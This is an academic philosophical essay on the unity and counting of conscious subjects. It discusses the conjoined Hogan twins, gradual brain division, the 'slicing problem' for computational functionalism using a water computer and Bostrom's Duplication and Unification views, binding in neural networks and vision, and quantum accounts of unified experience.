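Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian sisters, born in 2006, who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a deep structure that passes sensory signals to the cortex. Their brains grew together from the start, unlike the hemispheres of split-brain patients, which surgeons disconnected.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention that the twins have different personalities but can report each other's sensory experiences. Much of what people know about this comes from their family and journalists. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011, Susan Dominus described Tatiana reacting as if she felt the drink Krista was swallowing. Their family said that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana would try to scrape the taste off her own tongue when Krista ate it. They also said each girl could tell what the other was looking at.

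Hardly any published studies seem to have tested the twins' reported shared sensations under controlled conditions. In a proper test, researchers would choose an object at random and hide it from one twin and from the person asking the questions. They would also have to rule out cross-cueing, because sisters whose heads are joined could pick up each other's small movements, and they have had their whole lives to learn what those movements mean. The bridge between their brains makes direct transmission plausible, but we can't infer from it how much each twin experiences.

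If the reports are accurate, the ketchup may be an example of partial unity, in which the twins share a single experience of the taste. Krista has that experience together with pleasure and Tatiana has it together with disgust, but presumably nobody has the pleasure and the disgust together. Alternatively, one mouthful of ketchup may cause two experiences of taste, one in each girl. A controlled experiment could establish that Tatiana knows what Krista is eating, but it couldn't easily show whether there is one experience of the taste or two. In either case, the twins behave like two people with different likes and dislikes, so the connection between their brains evidently hasn't made them one person.

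### How functional theories explain unity

Functional theories of consciousness suggest ways to explain unity without a special relation between experiences. Global workspace theory naturally suggests that two pieces of information belong to one experience when the brain broadcasts them to the same systems for memory, planning and speech. After a complete cut, each hemisphere can still broadcast from its own frontal areas, so de Haan and colleagues think the theory implies two streams of consciousness. But a broadcast can reach all, most or few of the systems that might use it. For example, the deeper pathways may carry information about a flash's location to both hemispheres, but information about its shape to only one.

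On higher-order theories like Rosenthal's, a single thought about two states can unify them, as in Coleman's account of the purple and the tea. Rosenthal thinks we need only explain why our experiences appear unified to us. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that a brain could have several systems producing such thoughts. These systems might represent some of the same sensations and some different ones, and be only partly connected.

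These thoughts are often supposed to have the form "I am seeing red", which seems to require exactly one subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that in an unusual brain there might be no fact about whether the thought means "I am seeing red" or "we are seeing red". The thought might also be wrong about there being one subject. A person's habit of saying "I" is therefore weak evidence that there is only one subject.

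Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame. On his view, a brain process is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes, much as a person is famous to the extent that others know about her. In most people, a patch of red that influences what they say also influences their plans and finger movements. But an actor can be famous in one country and unknown in another, and similarly, the word "Texas" influenced Joe's drawing but not his speech.

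All these theories allow contents to be connected to different degrees, since information can travel more or less widely and systems can overlap. They most directly explain how contents are used together. Only someone who thinks that experiencing contents together is the same thing as using them together will think there is nothing more to explain.

### Cutting one fibre at a time

To support their claim that the number of subjects needn't be a definite whole number, Schwitzgebel and Nelson use Roelofs's example of two brains that are slowly joined. The argument works in reverse too, and Thomas Nagel used the gradual division of a brain for a similar purpose in 1971. Suppose there is one subject before the operation and there are two afterwards, and that the surgeon cuts one fibre at a time. There are four possibilities:

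- The number of subjects is the same throughout.
- There are never any subjects.
- The number changes suddenly when the surgeon cuts a particular fibre.
- It changes gradually, with cases in between.

The example excludes the first possibility, and hardly anyone believes the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find a sudden change unattractive, because it would mean that one fibre in 250 million made the difference between one subject and two. Anyone who insists on a sudden change also has to say that one occurs in every possible series of this kind, since a single gradual case is enough to prove Schwitzgebel and Nelson right.

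B.T. lost most of his callosum without any detectable effect. The neuroscientist Christof Koch sees this as support for integrated information theory, which predicts a point at which cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. But the case shows at most that the number of fibres can fall a long way before anything happens. B.T.'s remaining centimetre still contains a great many fibres, so the change could still be gradual as those are cut. Another patient, who may have had less of the splenium left, showed some signs of disconnection but not others. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that even when water freezes or a beam snaps under a load, close inspection reveals states in between.

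They offer two imaginary cases to show what an intermediate number of subjects might be like. In Tiny Overlap, two aliens share a little brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor. The aliens are plausibly two subjects. In Massive Overlap, a million things are experienced together, but a green dot on the left and a red dot on the right are not experienced with each other. This is plausibly one subject who is very slightly disunified. If the aliens' brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second, and somewhere in the middle there is no good reason to say "one" rather than "two".

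One could still get a whole number of subjects by counting each overlapping bundle of experiences separately, just as {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are two sets even though they share two members. But then Massive Overlap would contain two subjects merely because of two dots at the edge of vision, although the creature would think and act almost exactly like one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider this the wrong result. This way of counting would also fail if two experiences could be had together to some degree, because it would then be unclear which sets of experiences count as bundles.

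Fractions would not always be the best alternative either. They imagine an artificial mind in orbit that controls 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. The system might be one subject if the connections were close, and 201 if they were sparse. Saying that there were 101 subjects at the halfway point would be misleading, because the system would not be like a crowd of 101 people. A map of the connections might describe it better than a number, as it would a bank of merging clouds.

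Many people reply that this is inconceivable. Suppose we try to imagine Marcel feeling the warmth of his tea and tasting the cake, neither quite together nor quite apart. We can imagine the warmth with a very faint taste, but then he still experiences the two together. We can also imagine the taste alone, but there seems to be nothing between these two cases.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the demand is contradictory. To imagine the two experiences as the objector wants, we have to bring them together in our own unified imagination, and then they are no longer only partly unified. We also can't imagine what it is like to have Marcel's warmth together with the sonata that Odette is hearing across town, because nobody has both, but the two experiences can still exist. A creature with its nervous system spread among its tentacles might remember its partly unified experiences through memories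 that were themselves only partly unified.

This is a good reply for partial unity, where we can describe the arrangement exactly even though we can't picture it from the inside. A is had together with B, and B with C, but A is not had together with C. The reply is less satisfying when two experiences are supposed to be had together to some degree. The objector may be complaining that she doesn't understand that claim, and the comparison with Odette doesn't help her, because Marcel's warmth and Odette's sonata are not had together at all.

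## One computation divided between two computers

The hemispheres of a split-brain patient receive different signals and do different jobs, so if there are two subjects, each has some experiences the other lacks. *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a stranger case, a computer that would divide at the push of a button into two halves doing exactly the same thing.

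They challenge computational functionalism, the view that running the right program is enough for experience. Its defenders can hold that a program's method matters as well as its answers, but not that the material it runs on matters.

### A computer that runs on water

In this computer, pipes take the place of wires. A stream of water stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In one kind of gate, two input pipes send their jets across a cup that leads to the output pipe. If both inputs are running, the jets collide and the water falls into the cup. A single jet shoots past the cup into a drain, so water comes out only when both inputs are running. If the output and the drain change places, water comes out only when exactly one input is running.

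If the first gate's output and a constant stream both flow into a gate of the second kind, the two gates together let water out unless both of the first gate's inputs are running. Engineers call this a NAND gate, and a machine with enough of them can compute anything an ordinary computer can, within the limits of its memory. A swimming pool supplies the water, and a valve that opens at regular intervals serves as the clock. The machine would be enormous and would often go wrong, but a computational functionalist can't object to it in principle on those grounds. Suppose it runs a program that is enough for Marcel's experience of drinking tea.

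The gates work the same way at every depth, so they can be drawn on flat paper. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine a slit through the pool and through every pipe and gate, into which a thin, rigid sheet slides at the push of a button. The sheet divides every stream lengthwise into a front half and a back half, and both keep flowing. Food colouring poured into the front half leaves the water at the back clear. Two separate computers are now running Marcel's program in step, with no more water than before. Pushing the button again withdraws the sheet and reunites them.

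One can turn this into an argument against computational functionalism:

1. Some program is enough for Marcel's experience, whatever runs it.
2. Before the sheet goes in, one computer runs this program, and there is one experience.
3. Afterwards, two separate computers run it.
4. Either each run of the program has its own experience, or identical runs share a single one.
5. If each run has its own, the sheet creates a second subject, with experiences as rich as the first's, although the computation hasn't changed.
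6. If identical runs share one, a second subject appears later, when the halves start to differ. It appears at the first tiny difference, at some larger threshold or by degrees.
7. None of this is credible.
8. So no program is enough for experience whatever runs it.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do not take the last two steps. They say that a functionalist may accept any of these consequences but must say which. In a draft on computational theories of mind, Percy (2024) also doubts that arguments of principle can fully settle the matter. He thinks that certain complex algorithms might avoid the difficulties he finds in every algorithm specified so far.

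### What the sheet changes

A functionalist can accept that there are now two subjects. Each half could then be divided again, and ten rounds of division would give 1,024 Marcels, all tasting the same tea, if streams that thin still worked. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call such a procedure a consciousness-multiplying exploit. They expect some readers to feel that the total amount of experience should be related to the amount of matter involved. A functionalist has no reason to share this feeling. A publisher who reprints a novel on paper half as thick gets two complete copies from the same weight of paper.

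The suddenness of the change is more troubling. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had already asked when one mind would become two in a similar case with four stages. At first, a copper wire in a computer carries signals. Next, we imagine a plane running along the middle of the wire. Then a thin sheet of insulation replaces the imaginary plane. Finally, someone moves the two half-wires far apart. The same happens to every other wire, gate and memory register.

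Bostrom concludes that the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane through a computer doesn't change the computer, and moving two independent computers apart doesn't create another computer.

If no current was crossing the plane anyway, the insulation doesn't alter any signal. It only alters what would happen if something else changed. If someone blocked the upper half of the wire before it was insulated, current would flow round the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, and it allows the two halves to carry out different computations if they receive different inputs. On Bostrom's view, the number of minds depends on what would happen in cases like these.

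This clearly answers when there came to be two Marcels, and it also explains why there weren't two all along. The front half of the water was already following the program before the sheet went in, just as Marcel's brain minus one neuron does almost everything his brain does. But the front half couldn't yet do anything independently of the back.

On this answer, whether there is one toothache or two could depend on something that never happens, because exactly the same currents might flow with and without the insulation. Campero and colleagues list the objection that computation depends on what would have happened and consciousness doesn't. A functionalist already accepts that consciousness depends on what would have happened, since a system's organisation includes how it would have responded to other inputs. She can consistently say the same about the number of subjects, but people who already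 found this dependence odd will find it odder here.

### Whether identical experiences are one experience

On the other interpretation, both halves of the divided computer produce the same experience, just as two copies of a novel contain the same story. Bostrom calls this view Unification, and the view that there are two experiences Duplication. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons exchange matching parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. The person at one end never seems to move, yet he ends up at the other end, so Zuboff inferred that he was at both ends from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is where, and that there can be an experience at each end throughout, regardless of who has it.

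His best argument against Unification is that it makes whether a brain produces a new experience depend on brains it has no contact with. Marcel's brain might start producing a new experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in. At 10:34 it might stop, because a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in its next state.

Bostrom adds that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, chance has produced every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause any pain that wouldn't have existed anyway. We would also lose an explanation of how we learn from observation. Astronomers have measured the background radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers get 3.1 by mistake, but they are rare, so a reading of 2.7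 is good evidence of the true temperature. If each possible experience occurred only once, as Unification implies, the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones.

Bostrom thinks that consequences such as whether cruelty does harm are part of what it means to say that there are two experiences. Everyone agrees about the physical facts, so without some such connection the dispute would be only about words. If he is right, it need not be wishful thinking to reject a view because it would make cruelty harmless.

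Unification doesn't avoid sudden changes either. Suppose a leak makes one gate in the back half of the water computer give a different output. If the smallest difference is enough for a second subject, the leak creates the second subject that the sheet was supposed to create. If the difference has to reach a threshold, the second subject still appears suddenly, but at a larger difference. If the second subject appears gradually, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask which half contributes the additional fraction of a subject, since each half differs from the other by the same amount. They also describe an unpleasant moral consequence of Unification. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways, and Carol suffers least. Someone who wants fewer sufferers might make Carol's pain worse so that all three are in the same state, because there would then be only one experience of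 suffering.

### Fractions of an experience

It is easier to accept that subjects can appear by degrees if Duplication is true, and Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. One is to insulate the computer's components one at a time. At first, the signals from the two halves of each gate rejoin before reaching the next gate. A single gate is far too simple to have an experience, so there is still only one Marcel. As longer stretches of circuit become independent, and stay independent for longer, one of them will eventually be able to support a fragment of experience on its own. Marcel's taste of tea might then occur twice, while the rest of his experience occurs once.

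Bostrom doesn't consider this especially problematic, but it raises a question about unity that he doesn't discuss. If the warmth of the tea occurs once and the taste occurs twice, it is unclear which occurrence of the taste is experienced together with the warmth. If both are, this resembles Susan Hurley's case, in which two experiences are each had together with a third but not with each other.

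The other way is to put a leaky sheet through the whole computer at once, letting a signal cross at each point with probability *P*. When *P* is 1 there is effectively no barrier, and when *P* is 0 the insulation is perfect. If chance permanently fixes which points are open, some components are insulated and others aren't, as before. If each point instead keeps opening and closing at random, the halves will usually interfere with each other, but in an extremely lucky run every point will stay closed. It is hard to say whether two computers ran the program in that run or one computer merely looked like two.

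Bostrom approaches this through a single computer with unreliable parts. Each gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. If the program needs only 1,000 gate operations, all of them will be right in about one run in 23,000. He extends this to a series of such computers, each a little less reliable than the one before, until the gates' outputs are pure noise. From each computer, we take only a run in which every gate happened to give the right output. The first computer is running the program, but the last isn't, because its gates' outputs match the program only by coincidence.

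Bostrom finds it implausible that Marcel's experience vanishes at an exact level of reliability. It can't disappear piece by piece, since all the parts are equally unreliable. So he proposes that the whole experience remains but its quantity shrinks as the parts become less reliable. One computer might have a quantity of 0.85, and a computer with a leaky sheet might have a quantity between one and two.

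The quantity of an experience doesn't affect its intensity, so Marcel's tea would taste exactly as strong at 0.3 as at 1. Bostrom says there is less of the experience in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two people have identical ones. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's intermediate numbers of subjects depend on which experiences go together, whereas Bostrom is concerned with how many times the same experience occurs.

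One can object that a computer whose gates are right 99 per cent of the time fully runs a different program, whose rules are probabilistic. Neurons are unreliable too, and few people would infer that each of us has slightly less than one experience. If running the probabilistic program is enough for experience, nothing is missing from the lucky run. But this helps only near the beginning of the series, because at the end the output is just noise. Bostrom allows another description, on which there is no fact in the intermediate cases about whether the computer is running the program. A functionalist who dislikes the idea of 0.85 of a toothache can accept that description, but she then cannot say how much it matters to prevent a toothache in those cases.

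Bostrom also uses the idea of fractional quantities of experience against Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips. Chalmers argues that if Joe's experience faded, Joe would be wrong about his own experience. This argument has a real gap, because if only the quantity of experience fell, Joe would see bright red until the end and would be right to say so. However, Joe's chips are as reliable as his neurons were, so Bostrom's reason for believing in fractions gives no reason to think that Joe's experience would fade. Bostrom says that Chalmers's conclusion may well be plausible on other grounds.

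### Slicing a brain

Brains raise the same problem. Suppose surgeons could split every neuron in Marcel's head lengthwise and seal the halves, so that each half fired whenever the whole neuron would have. Real neurons wouldn't survive this, and thinner nerve fibres carry signals more slowly. But if some possible brain could survive it, we would have to say when a second subject appeared, and we would face the same choice between one experience and two as with the water computer. Even someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious would face that choice.

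Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that a good theory should handle cases like this, and they recommend theories on which the halves could not both have the original experience. If the amount of consciousness depended on the energy in a physical field, for instance, each half would have less of it than the whole. They admit that there might still be two subjects. The total amount of experience would then stay the same when the sheet went in, but the number of subjects would still change, and that change was the more troubling part of the original case. So the argument doesn't give us much reason to prefer these theories to computational functionalism, unless we already believe that experience is conserved.

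### Two programs on one processor

A single processor can keep two computations apart in time, rather than in space as a sheet does. An ordinary computer runs many programs by switching between them many times a second. It stores the state of one program in memory, works on another for a moment, and then goes back. Suppose a single processor alternates like this between a program for Marcel and a program for Albertine, using the same transistors for both.

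If computational functionalism is true, this one piece of hardware should support two subjects. Changing Marcel's inputs would not change what Albertine's program does, so the two pass Bostrom's test for independence. Marcel wouldn't notice the gaps, because his program does nothing during them. Anyone who thinks that a single experience needs a single physical thing that stays active for as long as the experience lasts will conclude that neither program is conscious.

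Running two copies of Marcel's program is harder to interpret. Some operating systems save memory by keeping one copy of whatever two programs have in common and making a second only when one program is about to change it. A computer could similarly do each calculation once and use the result for both copies of Marcel, as long as they receive the same inputs. If only one copy heard Albertine's voice, the computer would start calculating separately for each.

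Each copy could then diverge from the other, as in Bostrom's divided computer, but the computer performs only one series of calculations. It seems wrong to say that there are two experiences when the computer does no more work than it would for one. If it is wrong, independence isn't enough for a second subject. Bostrom could reasonably require separate activity as well, which the divided wires have and the shared calculations don't. But then counting subjects would require looking at what the hardware is doing as well as at the programs.

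### Separate units and one experience

In all these cases, we assumed that Marcel's program would give him a single, unified experience. In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) ask why it should. They argue that phenomenal binding needs an explanation even if our experience is often fragmented. Anyone who has seen two words at once has had two contents in one experience.

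Percy and Agarwal (2026), in *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks*, discuss the problem in networks of simple connected units. Each unit typically adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Together, the units might recognise a red square, though none of them has information about the whole picture. A person with a pencil and enough paper could do every unit's sum, one after another, and get the same answer. The network therefore joins red to square in the sense that it gives the right response. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think this kind of joining can happen one step at a time, while an experience of a red square requires the redness and the squareness to be present together. They mention an argument that if a network's computation involves experience at all, it would be more plausible for each unit or step to have its own experience.

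*Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* makes the much stronger claim that a system can bind contents into one experience only if its units emerge from its own activity. Designers determine an ordinary network's units in advance, so the network would not meet this condition however well it performed.

These arguments resemble James's point about a hundred feelings, and a functionalist can again reply that the experience belongs to the pattern and not to the units. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give two reasons why she can't just say that information processing binds experience. Marcel's molecules, neurons and brain regions all process information, but he has an experience at only one of these levels. And much of the processing in his brain is unconscious, although it exchanges information with the processing he is aware of. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson acknowledge that neither reason rules out the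 possibility that some special kind of processing binds experience.

*Binding Problem*, from the Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, argues that two sensations are either in the same experience or not, while the parts of a brain communicate to varying degrees. It concludes that communication can't be what puts sensations together. This assumes that there are no cases in between, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny. Even if there are none, a physical cause that varies smoothly can have an all-or-nothing effect, as when a slight change in how a coin is tossed changes which side it lands on. The argument is stronger against the view that being in one experience simply *is* a matter of communicating enough, because defenders of that view would have to explain why a certain amount is enough and slightly less isn't.

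The argument from separate units also applies to brains. Neurons are separate cells that receive signals and send them on. If that is a reason to deny that a network has one experience, it is equally a reason to deny that Marcel does, unless the relevant activity of his brain includes more than the signals between neurons.

### Whether vision has a binding problem

Some neuroscientists now doubt that the brain has to match colours to shapes or movements at all. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that this problem may arise only from the traditional picture, in which separate areas of the visual cortex deal with separate features. De Haan is also involved in the dispute about split brains.

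Scholte and de Haan conclude that the visual system may never take an object's features apart, because it deals with patterns of features that usually occur together. When researchers varied several properties of a stimulus at once, the same groups of neurons in a ferret's visual cortex responded to different combinations of orientation, length, speed and direction of movement. Recordings from thousands of neurons in mice gave a similar result. Patients thought to have lost only their perception of colour or of motion often had other visual problems too. Artificial neural networks recognise objects without separating the features and then rejoining them.

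Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that people sometimes see the wrong combinations. In one display, red dots in the centre move one way and green dots the other, while at the edges the directions are reversed. To people looking at the centre, the dots at the edges can seem to move in the same direction as the central dots of the same colour. In another display, a rotating pattern changes colour halfway through each turn, so neither colour goes with either direction. People still report that the pattern mostly turns clockwise while it is green. Such mistakes are hard to explain if the brain never has to match colours to movements.

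The evidence from artificial networks is also mixed. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell and colleagues traced many failures of then-leading models to the difficulty of representing several objects at once with shared resources. In *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues think it is still unclear whether vision models represent which features belong together or only which ones are present. Scholte and de Haan are probably right that the traditional division of labour is too neat, but Arnold's illusions suggest that the visual system still has to match some features.

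This dispute is about processing. If a single neuron responds to both red and square, the brain doesn't have to match them, but one can still ask why Marcel sees a red square at the same time as he hears a bell and tastes his tea. Scholte and de Haan themselves say that it remains a fundamental challenge to explain how activity spread across the brain creates coherent perception. In Arnold's illusions, someone who sees a green dot moving the wrong way has matched colour and movement incorrectly, but she still experiences them together, so their phenomenal binding is intact.

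### What integrated information theory says about binding

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson interpret integrated information theory as explaining phenomenal binding by what exists, rather than by how well a system matches features. On their reading, a set of neurons with the highest phi is one thing in its own right, and while it lasts, its members don't exist as separate things. Marcel's neurons therefore don't need to pool many small experiences, because only the whole set exists to have an experience.

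If the water computer had the right causal structure, dividing it with a sheet would still produce two subjects, each as conscious as the whole had been. But the theory specifies which physical sets of units to count, which a description of the program alone doesn't.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think integrated information theory has difficulty with change, because the set of neurons with the highest phi shifts constantly as brain activity does. Suppose that Marcel's experience depends on one region of his brain, and that another region, sharing no neurons with the first, gradually comes to have a higher phi. If Marcel stays in the first region, there is now another conscious being in his head, with a higher phi than his. If he moves to the new region, he gets there without passing through anything in between.

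The first option seems more natural on the theory's own terms. The two regions don't overlap, so the second would have had its own experience even before its phi overtook the first's, and nothing has to jump from one place to another. But defenders of the theory would have to accept that the subject who talks and drinks tea might not be the one with the highest phi in his brain, so they could no longer find him just by looking for the maximum.

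The theory's defenders could also deny that Marcel lasts from one moment to the next, and say that each moment has its own subject. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson list this among the possible escapes, along with denying that phenomenal binding needs an explanation. They also consider giving up the claim that a conscious whole replaces its parts. In the alternatives they consider, however, our experience no longer seems to affect what we do, which contradicts the theory's starting point that whatever exists must make a difference. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson don't think that any of this refutes the theory. Its defenders have accepted stranger consequences before, and denying that a subject lasts probably requires them to give up the least, since the theory was designed to identify what is conscious at a given moment, not who it was a moment earlier.

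## Entangled particles and electromagnetic fields as the basis of unity

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson doubt that a network of separate units can have one experience. Other writers have the same doubt about a brain, if it is only a collection of separate cells, and conclude that something in physics must join Marcel's neurons into a single thing. Most of them look to quantum entanglement, and a few to the brain's electromagnetic field. Their arguments differ in detail but have roughly this form:

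1. Marcel's taste of cake and his feeling of warmth really are parts of one experience. He doesn't just use or report them together.
2. One experience needs one physical thing as its basis. A collection that people merely find it convenient to count as one thing isn't enough.
3. Classical parts that act on one another locally never form one thing in this sense, because the complete state of the whole is just the states of its parts.
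4. So the basis of Marcel's experience must be something else.

"Locally" means that each part directly affects only what is next to it, as one domino knocks over the next. Pearce's *Non-Materialist Physicalism* argues that such parts can't share an experience. It compares neurons that fire at the same moment with people who each feel a pinprick at the same moment. Pearce says that no giant mind in agony would appear, even if the people were in radio contact. This argument is very like James's row of men, and it will persuade only those who already agree that such a mind couldn't exist.

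A functionalist can accept the first and third premises, but she rejects the second. Two people who play chess by post are playing one game, although they move in different towns and no physical object is the game. She thinks an experience is unified in a similar way, by how its parts affect each other. Her opponents will say that a game is unified only because people treat it as one game, whereas Marcel's experience is unified however anyone treats it. But neurons affect each other whether or not anyone is watching, so her answer to James works here too. It is also unclear why a unified experience should need a unified basis, since nobody expects the basis of an experience of purple to be purple.

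### A pair of particles with one state

Suppose that when a physicist measures a certain kind of particle, the result is always either 0 or 1. Physicists write |00⟩ for a pair of particles that would both certainly give 0, and |11⟩ for a pair that would both certainly give 1. An entangled pair can be in the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

The probability of each joint result is the square of the number in front of it. Both numbers here are 1/√2, so half the time both particles give 0 and half the time both give 1.

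If each particle had a definite state of its own, the first would be in some state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ and the second in some state *c*|0⟩ + *d*|1⟩. Multiplying these gives *ac*|00⟩ + *ad*|01⟩ + *bc*|10⟩ + *bd*|11⟩. The entangled state contains only |00⟩ and |11⟩, so *ad* would have to be zero. But then *a* or *d* would be zero, and |00⟩ or |11⟩ would disappear as well. So no two separate states combine to give the entangled state.

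Each particle in the entangled pair has an even chance of giving 0 or 1, as does an unentangled particle in the definite state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. For the unentangled particle, another measurement has a certain result, but any measurement on one member of the pair alone has an even chance of giving either result. Physicists call this condition an even mixture.

The mixtures of the individual particles do not determine the state of the pair. In the state (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, with a minus sign, each particle taken alone is in exactly the same even mixture as before, but the pair is in a different state. If a physicist makes that other measurement on both particles, the results always agree in the first pair and always disagree in the second.

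Entangled pairs are more than correlated. Suppose a machine puts one coin in each of two boxes, either both heads up or both tails up, with equal chances. Each coin has an even chance of being heads, and we couldn't work out from these two chances that the coins always match. But each coin is already either heads up or tails up, and the chances only express our ignorance of which. The complete state of the pair, such as "both heads", therefore includes the complete state of each coin. In standard quantum mechanics, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is the complete state of an entangled pair, but it includes no complete state of either particle.

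*Beyond the Stalemate* (2014) suggests that entanglement solves James's problem because entangled variables are no longer independent, and so can give rise to an experience that is a new whole. But the coins aren't independent either, and nobody thinks they form a new whole. The argument therefore has to rely on the stronger fact that entangled particles have no complete states of their own.

### Subjects that merge when they become entangled

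James wrote that a hundred feelings remain the same however closely one packs them together. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) agree that this would be true in a classical world, where the parts keep their properties and these determine the properties of the whole, but they deny that it is true of entangled systems. They cite the philosopher Paul Teller, who pointed out that classical relations depend on what each thing is like by itself, while some quantum relations don't. For example, two coins match because of how each one lies, but the agreement between two entangled particles doesn't follow from anything about either particle.

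Gambini and Pullin are panprotopsychists. In their view, the world consists of systems in certain states and the events these systems produce in one another. When an electron flies towards a photographic plate, its state gives it some chance of making a dot at each of many places, and then a dot appears at one of them. They suppose that the state has an inner side, something like an inclination, and that the dot's appearance is a primitive act of will. When an apparatus puts an atom into a new state, the atom has a primitive perception. They borrow much of this from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and call the systems proto-subjects. A proto-subject lasts from the event that prepares its state to the event it finally produces in something else.

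In *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, Gambini and Pullin (2025) say that two proto-subjects become one if they interact and become entangled, and otherwise remain two. On this view, Marcel would be a very large proto-subject, an entangled system of molecules or photons connected to his neurons. When he tastes his tea, his neurons change the state of this system, and when he lifts the cup, the system makes certain neurons fire.

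Gambini and Pullin's proposal is a physical version of fusion, in which small subjects cease to exist when they combine. Entangled electrons keep their mass and charge, which was a problem for other versions of fusion, but they no longer have definite states of their own, and Gambini and Pullin attribute experience to states. Gambini and Pullin can also partly answer Coleman's complaint that fusion needs a special law, because the entangled state follows from the same equations that describe the separate particles. However, those equations don't imply that each state has only one subject. Gambini and Pullin have to add this assumption, which is the part James wanted explained.

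Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, claims that the solution works whether quantum states are real features of things or only represent what an observer knows. The claim is doubtful in the second case. If the pair's state only represents an observer's knowledge, the even mixtures may mean only that the observer can't predict what either particle will do. It wouldn't follow that the particles had lost anything, or that two proto-subjects had become one.

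Gambini and Pullin also think they can solve the palette problem, which is how a few basic qualities could produce every colour and smell. Describing how *n* coins lie takes *n* entries, but describing an entangled state of *n* particles can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so there are more than enough states to go with every experience anyone could have. But 300 coins can also lie in 2³⁰⁰ different ways, and having enough states doesn't explain why one goes with the smell of roses and another with jealousy.

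### Superposed neurons

Pearce thinks that experience is what the fields of quantum physics are in themselves. On the usual account, when Marcel sees a chair, neurons that respond to its colour, edges and shape fire at about the same time. Pearce believes that this is only how it looks through slow instruments. He suggests that at much shorter timescales these neurons are together in a quantum superposition, a single state that combines several alternatives. Contact with its surroundings would destroy each superposition almost immediately, and another would follow. He estimates that a mind goes through from 10¹³ to more than 10²⁰ of these "frames" every second.

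He proposes an experiment to test this:

1. Grow a network of living neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several objects.
2. Find out by ordinary methods which neurons fire together when it recognises each object.
3. Look for the interference that a superposition of neurons would produce, in the way that physicists have detected interference with large carbon molecules.
4. Check whether the superposed neurons are exactly those that fire together when the network recognises the object.

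If there is no interference, quantum mechanics breaks down somewhere between molecules and networks of neurons, as theories of spontaneous collapse predict. If there is interference but it is unrelated to what the network recognises, the superpositions are just noise. Pearce predicts interference that perfectly matches what the network recognises. He says nobody can do the experiment yet, because the neurons have to stay warm and the superpositions would be so brief.

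Pearce deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong. But a perfect match would be evidence about physics and would leave open whether a superposition feels like anything. A functionalist could accept the result and conclude that the brain's functional organisation includes some very fast quantum processes. She might also ask whether the network in the dish experienced the objects it recognised, as Pearce's view seems to imply.

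Pearce's timescale causes another difficulty. Light travels about 0.03 millimetres in 10⁻¹³ seconds, not much more than the width of a neuron's cell body. The neurons for colour and shape may be centimetres apart, so nothing that happens within a frame could connect them. Pearce can say that earlier interactions had already entangled them. But neurons have also interacted with the blood and bone around them, so he would have to explain why the frame includes the neurons for colour and shape but not the skull.

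### Georgiev's argument against functionalism

Pearce argues that classical neurons can't have a unified experience. Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, objects to functionalism in a classical world for a reason that doesn't depend on unity. In classical physics, the present state of Marcel's brain and its surroundings determines everything the brain will do. The equations contain positions, speeds and forces, but no experiences. Georgiev imagines calculating the brain's future twice, once assuming that it produces experience and once assuming that it doesn't. Both calculations give the same result. He concludes that experience would have no effects, so evolution couldn't have favoured it.

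A functionalist can reply that pain is a functional state of the brain, not something extra that the brain produces, so it has whatever effects that state has. The equations for the molecules of a gas don't include temperature either, but a rise in temperature can still burst a balloon, because temperature is a matter of how the molecules move. Georgiev's two calculations describe the same brain, so the functionalist will say that either both describe a brain with experience or neither does, and that anyone who disagrees is assuming that zombies are possible.

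Georgiev's solution is to identify experience with the quantum state of the brain. He argues that this fits the privacy of experience, because nobody can find out an unknown quantum state by measuring it. On this view, a surgeon sees only how Marcel's mind looks from outside. But the equations of quantum mechanics, like the classical ones, contain no term for experience. If Georgiev can say that a quantum state is an experience and therefore has effects, a functionalist can say the same of a functional state.

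He also believes that nobody could upload a mind to a silicon chip. A system's quantum state determines what one would find by measuring it, including which atoms it contains. If a chip had exactly the quantum state of Marcel's brain, measuring it would never reveal silicon, so it would be a brain. This is correct about quantum states, but a functionalist only wants to copy the brain's organisation, which needn't include the kinds of atoms in it.

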